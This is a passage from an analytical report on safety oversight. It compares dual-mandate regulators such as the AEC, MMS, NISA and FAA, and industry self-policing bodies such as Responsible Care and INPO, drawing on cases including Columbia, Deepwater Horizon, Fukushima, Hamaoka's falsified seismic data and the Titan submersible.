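| Analyse hazards across the whole vehicle | From 2001 the programme required Boeing to study hazards only in separate subsystems. |
| Verify launch readiness independently | The official who ran the pre-launch safety review also advised the shuttle programme. |

The waiver power would have given the authority a veto over flying any shuttle that failed to meet a standard, even if the programme manager wanted to fly it. The Board also wanted headquarters to control the programme's safety staff directly and to fund them separately.

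The Board's models were mainly the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programmes. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In these programmes, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that comments on other people's work. This addresses the problem of safety staff who know too little to argue. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies Air Force launches. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial rockets. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures came from a briefing at a forum linked to the corporation, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in many other ways.

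An authority that loses nothing from delays may refuse approval too often. The Board accepted this risk to give the authority as much say as the programme manager, which is reasonable given that two crews had died in 113 Shuttle flights.

### What NASA built

NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority. It later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical authorities. It still funds them separately from the programmes, but standards and waivers no longer have the single owner that the Board had described.

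An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, according to BTW Media. On that flight the tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused launches again to redesign the tank. Neither fact is much evidence about the technical authority, because the Board had asked only for a detailed plan for it before flights resumed.

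After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more times before it was retired in 2011, without losing another crew. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. NASA also redesigned the external tank and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much of any improvement came from changing who could overrule whom.

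## Agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry

NASA's managers had to keep the shuttle flying and also decide when it was safe to fly. A regulator with a dual mandate, to help an industry grow and to police its safety, faces a similar conflict.

Growth has an advantage over safety because officials can measure it every year, in reactors licensed or royalties collected, while a disaster may not happen for decades. Suppose an industry has a 1 in 40 chance of a disaster each year. Someone who runs the agency for five years has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one. If they rush approvals and double the yearly risk, the chance rises to about 23 per cent, so they would still be more than 75 per cent likely to leave office with faster growth to their credit and no disaster.

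*Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's study of how the US government reorganised its offshore drilling regulator, reports that federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil from 1975 through 2009, less than a third of what they had spilled in the ten years before. In 2010, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Less than three weeks later, a single well had an accident and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels in three months, about 40 times the total for the previous 35 years.

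### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress established the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made commercial nuclear power possible, required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, writes in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". This aim was defensible, because safety rules cost money and some are not worth it. But the AEC had to decide which requirements were excessive while also being responsible for the industry's growth.

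The conflict became most visible in a dispute over emergency core cooling. If a large pipe breaks in an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the water that cools the core escapes, and an emergency system has to replace it before the fuel overheats. Tests on a small model at the AEC's Idaho laboratory had raised doubts that the replacement water would reach the core. The AEC held public hearings on new rules from January 1972 to July 1973, which turned into a wider argument about whether nuclear plants were safe. The AEC announced new requirements in December 1973.

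The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could still tighten its rules while it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The dual mandate did more obvious damage to its credibility than to its rulemaking. When the AEC accepted a compromise on reactor cooling, outsiders could not tell whether its engineers thought the compromise was safe or its managers wanted more reactors. In September 1974, a respected technical leader at the Idaho laboratory resigned publicly and made serious allegations against the agency.

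Congress divided the AEC that year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent five-member body, took over safety regulation, and a new energy research agency took over development. According to the NRC's summary of its own history, critics had widely called the AEC's dual mandate a conflict of interest.

The NRC's early years are a poor test of the change from the AEC. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant started a serious fire by using a lit candle to look for air leaks, and the Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979. Both plants' designs dated from the AEC's time, though the NRC had four years to look for weaknesses at Three Mile Island before the accident.

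### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) got its dual mandate from an earlier attempt at reform. Before 1982, one part of the Interior Department sold offshore leases while another, the US Geological Survey, managed them and collected the royalties. The Survey was bad at collecting royalties, and an independent panel accused it of losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt therefore created the MMS to lease offshore land, regulate the drilling and collect the money. A House committee blamed the old division of work for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Carrigan found that most commentators did not object to combining leasing and safety, and some wanted the new agency to take over onshore minerals as well.

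Congress then showed much more interest in production than in safety. From 1982 to 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that discussed offshore regulation substantially. From 1996 to 2009, they testified at only one hearing that gave regulation significant attention, and it was mainly about drilling on land. In 1995, Congress also waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, before the industry had the technology to drill there safely.

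The safety decision that most clearly suffered was whether to require safety management systems. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, had written a recommended practice for these systems and had worked with the MMS on them since the early 1990s. The MMS began preliminary work on a rule in 2006, but the government made the practice compulsory only in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

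The API both lobbies for offshore drilling and writes technical standards. ThinkProgress, a partisan outlet, reported that the presidential commission on the disaster considered the API compromised. Regulators had some reason to use the industry's knowledge. Deep water was a new environment, and a senior MMS official argued in 2001 that regulators and companies had to work out its requirements together. The rule issued after the disaster adopted the API's text. But if the practice was good enough to require in 2010, there was no obvious safety reason to leave it voluntary for so long.

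### What the Deepwater Horizon commission found

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. President Obama appointed the national Oil Spill Commission, which reported in January 2011. Rusch, in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, quotes its conclusion that the immediate causes were identifiable mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Halliburton's cement for the well had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report. Without fully appreciating the risks, officials made several decisions that saved the companies time and money.

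BP had a measurement problem similar to the regulator's. It could report that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, more than process safety, which includes keeping equipment from leaking or exploding. Unlike ordinary injuries, refinery explosions are too rare to track with annual counts.

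The commission also blamed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The agency also lacked money, technical expertise and adequate regulations. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's co-chair, Bob Graham, said the Interior Department had consistently put revenue ahead of safety.

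It is less clear that the pressure came from inside the MMS. Its revenue staff worked in Colorado, far from the offshore programme in the Gulf region. The agency's worst scandal, in which nine employees took gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, involved the revenue side. Carrigan gives more weight to politics. In a 1990 Gallup poll, people who put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one. By early 2010, those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. Two presidents and Congress also wanted more drilling. Even an agency without revenue staff would have faced much of that pressure.

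### Dividing the offshore agency and reuniting it

In May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that the Minerals Management Service be split up. An interim agency handled both leasing and safety for more than a year, and by the end of 2011 each function had its own bureau.

| Period | Leasing | Safety enforcement | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1982 | Bureau of Land Management and Geological Survey | Geological Survey | Geological Survey |
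| 1982–2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| From 2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Under the 2026 merger | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

The commission's co-chairs thought the interim arrangement did not go far enough, because all its divisions still reported to the same senior official. The commission wanted an independent safety authority. Salazar's final arrangement created a separate safety bureau but kept it in the department that sold the leases.

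Carrigan argues that the division was largely symbolic and did little to change how staff on the different tasks worked together. The timing supports him, because the two most important new safety rules, one on drilling and one on workplace safety, appeared in October 2010, when a single agency still handled both leasing and enforcement. Public attention seems to have produced the rules, with help from extra money. The administration had asked Congress to add $66 million in budget authority to its original request, an increase of 36 per cent.

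Political attention to offshore regulation then faded, with the number of hearings falling from 13 in 2010 to three in 2012. Yet the separate safety bureau issued another rule in April 2013, which let any worker stop a dangerous operation and required companies to use independent auditors. One rule is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency responsible only for safety may keep working on it after politicians lose interest.

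In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would put leasing and safety enforcement back in one agency. It said the new agency would improve coordination and reduce duplication while keeping all existing protections, much the same argument as for the MMS in 1982. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, the head of an offshore trade association says that two agencies administering the same law can cause inconsistencies and delays. These are real drawbacks, especially if Carrigan is right that the separation achieved little. Revenue collection stays separate, as Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026) notes.

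Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that critics in Congress had asked for an investigation because they were concerned the merger could weaken oversight. Five days later, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that the department had gone ahead.

The timing makes the merger riskier. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). If the new agency misses a sale, it will be much more obvious than if it misses a hazard, which may stay hidden for years. The director of the old safety bureau could press for more inspections without having to explain a late sale.

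*Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, which had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well. His new job doesn't show that he favoured Halliburton in office. But the hope of such jobs can lead to regulatory capture, and neither dividing nor merging agencies removes that hope.

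### Fukushima and the regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated nuclear plants, was nominally a separate safety body, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power.

By 2006, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the electricity the plant needed to cool its reactors. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and NISA did not require it to. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, and three reactors melted down.

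Japan's parliament, the Diet, chartered its first independent inquiry, NAIIC (2012), to investigate the accident. After 900 hours of hearings, the commission concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, it traced the root causes to "organizational and regulatory systems" rather than to the competence of particular people.

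Because the commission blamed the system, replacing officials would be a weaker response to its findings. The findings are also evidence against a partial separation like the one Salazar chose, because NISA had its own staff and safety task but was still not independent of a ministry with other aims.

### How the new Japanese regulator missed false earthquake data

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside the industry ministry. The Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, became a hard test of the new regulator. Its operator, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. The NRA had to approve an estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might face.

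Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated 20 possible sets of earthquake waves and used the one closest to the average. But its employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A reviewer who saw only the final 20 would have found that they matched Chubu's description. To detect the manipulation, the NRA would have needed the calculations Chubu had discarded, or enough staff to repeat the work.

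Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) approved the plant's earthquake estimate in September 2023, as The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* reports. It learned of the manipulation only in February 2025, from a whistleblower. In January 2026 it said it was scrapping the plant's safety review, according to the Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026).

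A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices. Workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications to restart the Hamaoka units.

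Independence helped here, but only after the NRA learned of the problem. The NRA stopped a restart that the government wanted, whereas NISA had not made TEPCO act despite knowing about the tsunami risk. But the NRA still depended on the operator for its data, as the FAA had depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. Moving a regulator out of an industry ministry does not reduce that dependence.

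### Why removing the FAA's promotional duty did not prevent capture

The FAA also began with a dual mandate to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety, set by the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. This mandate drew criticism after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996, according to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* became law on 9 October, less than five months after the crash. Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, a summary for voters, says the act removed the FAA's role in promoting the airline industry and left the agency responsible only for promoting safety.

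More than 20 years later, congressional investigators found that FAA officials called Boeing a customer and that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour. Habit may partly explain this, since a change in the law does not change how officials have learned to see their job. But it can't fully explain it, because important parts of the FAA's relationship with Boeing date from after 1996. The FAA created the ODA programme in 2005, and Congress pushed for more delegation in 2018.

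The 1996 law changed the FAA's stated purpose, but the agency still had too few engineers to check a new airliner and no source of information about the design other than the manufacturer. So an official with no duty to promote Boeing could still come to depend on its goodwill.

Removing the FAA's promotional duty still had some value. An FAA manager who put Boeing's schedule ahead of safety could no longer claim to be carrying out one of the agency's legal tasks. Critics could judge the FAA's decisions on safety alone, which was harder to do with the AEC or the MMS.

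### How the pressure to promote nuclear power returned

The NRC has had no promotional arm since Congress divided the AEC. But in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a wholesale overhaul of nuclear regulation. The order directed the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the reforms respond to urgent demand for electricity from artificial intelligence, data centres and industry. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), he described the goal as a balance between protecting the public and "promoting cost-effective operation and licensing". The AEC tried to strike a similar balance in the 1950s.

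One of the proposed changes would end a 50-year-old rule that companies must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. Nieh says the limits will not change. He compares the rule to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road with a 55 mph limit, which would confuse everyone without making the road safer. Some specialists agree with him. In WYSO's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey said that the rule had forced companies into ever stricter measures and that people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that ending the rule would remove the incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public.

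Nieh has a point about vagueness, but his claim that safety will not suffer is harder to accept. The NRC has kept its model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the radiation dose, with no safe threshold. On that model, a worker who receives 4 rem in a year runs twice the added risk of one who receives 2, though both are under the limit of 5. If companies let doses rise, the model implies more cancers. Nieh's claim holds only if companies keep doses down voluntarily, or if the model exaggerates the danger of low doses. He says the science on low doses is unsettled and that the proposal does not try to settle it.

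Another new rule lets companies applying for reactor licences reuse test data from demonstration programmes at the Departments of Energy and Defense. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's work on developing nuclear power, so the rule partly reconnects the development and regulatory work that Congress separated in 1974. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reusing good data is sensible, provided the NRC has staff who can recognise inadequate data.

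Bradley Crowell, a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced employees and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff.

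## Industry bodies that police their own members

As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) loses experienced staff, more depends on the nuclear industry's own inspectors. They work for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which was set up and is funded by the companies that run American reactors. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that such bodies exist because one firm's failure often harms the whole industry. But each firm would gain most by letting the others pay for improvements while sharing the better reputation, so an industry body needs some way to make all its members improve.

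Like INPO, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed a disaster. INPO inspects its members and can penalise them, but Responsible Care had very little such power and, for more than a decade, mostly relied on chemical companies to judge themselves.

### How Bhopal led to Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so an accident at a careless company also hurt the reputation of careful ones.

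Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public and government distrusted. The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American version of Responsible Care dates from October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to follow ten principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with neighbours, and together listed more than 100 management practices.

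The codes specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited how far the association could punish members.

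There was still reason to think self-policing might work, because chief executives could embarrass a laggard in a private meeting and companies with good environmental departments could teach the others. But a company could also join for the sake of its reputation and change nothing. If enough did that, the public could learn little about a company from its membership.

### What happened to members' pollution

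King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that companies report. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported.

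The firms that joined already polluted more than comparable firms, and their emissions relative to the rest of the industry then improved more slowly than those of non-members. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. The industry as a whole still reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the trade association could truthfully cite a large improvement, though its programme may have done little to produce it.

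The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

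Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that firms choose whether to join, which can bias comparisons of members and non-members in either direction. A firm with plants that are hard to clean up might join to get help, while a clean firm might join because it would cost nothing. To isolate the effect of membership, they used the circumstances of a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership would become cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana emissions did change, membership would be the likelier cause. The method assumes that the company does not install the same new equipment in Louisiana as it did in New Jersey.

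An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no statistically significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so joining would have offset three to four years of that decline.

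The size of the effect differs between the two versions and clearly depends on the sample and the model, so the exact figure is not reliable. But on average, neither version found the reduction that the programme promised, and even the most favourable end of the early estimate was small.

According to King and Lenox, joining a clean-up programme could make a company pollute more because membership works as a smoke screen. When good and bad companies all display the same badge, campaigners find it harder to pick out the worst polluter, and after an accident a company can claim that it followed accepted practice. With less outside pressure, some managers will spend less on pollution control.

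Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved. The programme may have helped most where members already had a strong reason to use what they learned. An explosion immediately harms the company that has it, whereas a plant's neighbours may never notice a steady release of solvent.

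### Why outside certification did not solve the problem

By 2002 the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was replacing the codes. It responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification for Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

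The new requirement let researchers compare members before and after certification with companies that had never joined. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

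These results are evidence against the popular idea that self-regulation mainly needs an outside auditor. An auditor who certifies a management system checks whether the company has set targets and follows its own procedures, so a company with unambitious targets could pass. Certification may still have helped. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect, and if membership had already made plants safer, certification had less room to improve them.

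### How INPO evaluates a nuclear plant

The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes INPO's own account of the methods it has developed since Three Mile Island. The account covers how INPO intends the system to work more than how often the system fails.

Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Its budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It has a staff of about 375, some of them on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. The visiting evaluators therefore include people who do the same jobs at other plants and can recognise a poor maintenance routine.

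INPO visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, run to the standards of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, alternate with visits by smaller teams whose size depends on the plant's record. Before a visit, the team studies the plant's data. On site, it compares what it sees with industry standards that cover 15 areas and often go beyond federal rules. It then briefs the utility's chief executive on its findings, including those on the plant's safety culture.

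The company receives a written report and an overall numerical rating. INPO expects it to correct every weakness the team identified and checks that it has done so. Between visits, one INPO official follows the data from about six plants and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. Plants whose performance declines get more attention, and the worst must accept a recovery plan with help from INPO and other companies.

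The reports are confidential because, INPO argues, plant staff would not speak frankly if outsiders could use their words against them. But chief executives did see how other utilities were rated. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed them the latest ratings of each utility by name. Executives who could ignore a critical report in private had to sit among their peers while everyone read their utility's rating.

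A company with a bad rating also pays higher insurance premiums. Members have told INPO to give its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, so the insurer can penalise a company without publishing anything.

If a company still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. The last step is suspension from INPO. INPO's policy also requires it to ensure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal regulations that the company has not reported. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC one of its plant assessments, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

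The NRC has its own inspectors and sorts reactors into five performance categories. A reactor in the fifth must shut down until its owner deals with the problems, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants*. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can be polite to a reluctant company because both know the NRC could step in.

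### Why one plant's accident threatens all the others

The title of Rees's book refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island. One company ran the damaged reactor, but the NRC imposed new requirements on every utility, and the public turned against nuclear power in general. A second accident might have ended the industry, so each company's future depended on how well the weakest company ran its plant.

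Reactor owners also share some of the financial risk of accidents. If an accident causes more damage than the responsible company's liability insurance covers, federal law makes the owners of other reactors contribute. A collective insurer spreads the cost of damage to a plant among its members. This gives each chief executive a financial reason to care about maintenance at other companies' plants.

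Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may have been harder for them because of the kind of loss they shared. Fishermen who police each other's catches all lose if the fish disappear. A chemical company's pollution mostly harms its neighbours, and it harms other chemical companies only if the public notices and blames them. A trade association could therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was well suited to this because its original purpose was to shield members from harmful regulation.

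INPO says it does not campaign for nuclear power, since doing so could undermine its objectivity. This separation deserves watching as the industry expands. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes INPO as eager to show how its work has helped utilities and new entrants take advantage of growth opportunities. Helping a new company learn to run a reactor safely is well within INPO's purpose, but an organisation that counts new reactors as its own success may hesitate to give one a bad rating.

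Nuclear companies also found it easier to cooperate. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that there were fewer of them and that regulation limited competition between them. Some utilities now compete in certain areas, but INPO says they still share safety information.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's admirers often cite the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant without getting the problems fixed. In early 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the company's senior management was at fault and that its recovery plan was inadequate. The company's top executives soon left.

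The NRC could close a plant, but it was in a poor position to tell a company's directors that they had the wrong chief executive. INPO could tell them so with the authority of the rest of the industry. But INPO's earlier, quieter criticism had not been enough, and Pate's intervention succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant, when every month of delay was costing the company money.

At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, INPO failed to prevent a much more dangerous problem. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held in the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, coolant would have escaped through the hole. The corrosion had gone on for years, so INPO had evaluated the plant while it was happening, but its visits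 did not lead the company to find the damage in time.

The NRC did little better. Its staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

Davis-Besse is serious evidence against peer evaluation because so much of the system was in place. The company belonged to INPO, peers visited, poor ratings had consequences, and a powerful regulator provided backup. None of this helped while nobody looked closely at the corroding part of the reactor's lid. The problem was not visible in output figures either, since a reactor can run at full power while its lid corrodes. BP's falling injury rates were similarly poor indicators of the risk of a refinery explosion.

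### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable. INPO reports that the median plant is now available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest ever. But it also reports that emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level.

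In 2010, INPO's leaders presented the earlier part of this record to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill as an example of successful self-regulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from the record for AI companies.

Researchers cannot tell from the record how much INPO contributed, because every nuclear utility belonged to it and there are no similar non-member plants for comparison. They could make that comparison for Responsible Care because many chemical companies never joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that programmes in concentrated industries often lack a comparison group.

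Other things changed too. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the closure of some poorly performing plants raised the industry's average. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to keep their reactors running. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the improvement since 2000 to the utilities' culture, a strong independent NRC, the NRC's greater focus on the most important risks, and INPO. NEI lobbies for nuclear companies and has an interest in praising self-regulation, which makes the credit it gives the regulator more convincing.

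INPO probably made a difference. It gave companies a quick way to learn from each other's mistakes, and at Peach Bottom it influenced appointments that the NRC could not. But the evidence consists of a plausible mechanism, a few cases and a good trend, which is far too little to promise the same results elsewhere.

INPO also has critics who think it demands too much. Jack Devanney, a blogger, calls it a bloated monopoly controlled by the big utilities and says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. He argues that INPO has no reason to weigh costs because it has no competitor and a mandate to put safety first. He may be right that it creates too much paperwork, but the utilities' chief executives sit on INPO's board and approve its dues, so they have a reason to restrain it and the power to do so.

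### The company that refused outside checks

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people on board died, including Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, which operated the submersible. A two-year U.S. Coast Guard investigation found that the deaths were preventable (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

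Ships and submersibles can go through classification, in which an independent society checks the design and construction against published rules. OceanGate did not have its submersible Titan classed. In 2019 it argued publicly that explaining every innovation to outsiders would slow the company down, and that operators' mistakes caused most accidents. Nobody, including the societies, had much experience with carbon-fibre hulls that carried passengers to such depths. The complaint about innovation therefore had some merit, but the lack of experience was also a reason to test the hull more thoroughly before selling seats.

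Investigators blamed the Titan submersible's implosion on OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*. PortNews adds that the company did not investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives and suppressed safety concerns. Deliso (2025) reports in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* that Stockton Rush, OceanGate's CEO, had received repeated warnings about the danger.

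In 2018 more than three dozen submersible specialists, organised through a committee of the Marine Technology Society, signed a letter urging Rush to have Titan classed. They warned that an accident could have serious consequences for everyone in the industry. This was Rees's argument about shared fate, made by people who understood the technology. Rush could ignore the letter because they had no power over his insurance, his customers or his right to dive.

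The Coast Guard would also have benefited from stronger powers. *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025) quotes Jason Neubauer, the chair of the Coast Guard's Titan investigation, calling for stronger oversight and clear options for operators who try new concepts outside the existing rules.

### The conditions under which peer policing works

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Submersible specialists and OceanGate |
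|---|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Mainly reputation | Reputation, new regulation and insurance costs | Mainly reputation |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Peers visit about every two years | Classification, if the company asked for it |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, suspension | None |
| Membership | About a tenth of the firms King and Lenox studied, with a third of the plants | Every licensed company | Voluntary |
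| Regulator in reserve | Enforced pollution laws but not the codes | Can shut a plant | Had few effective options |

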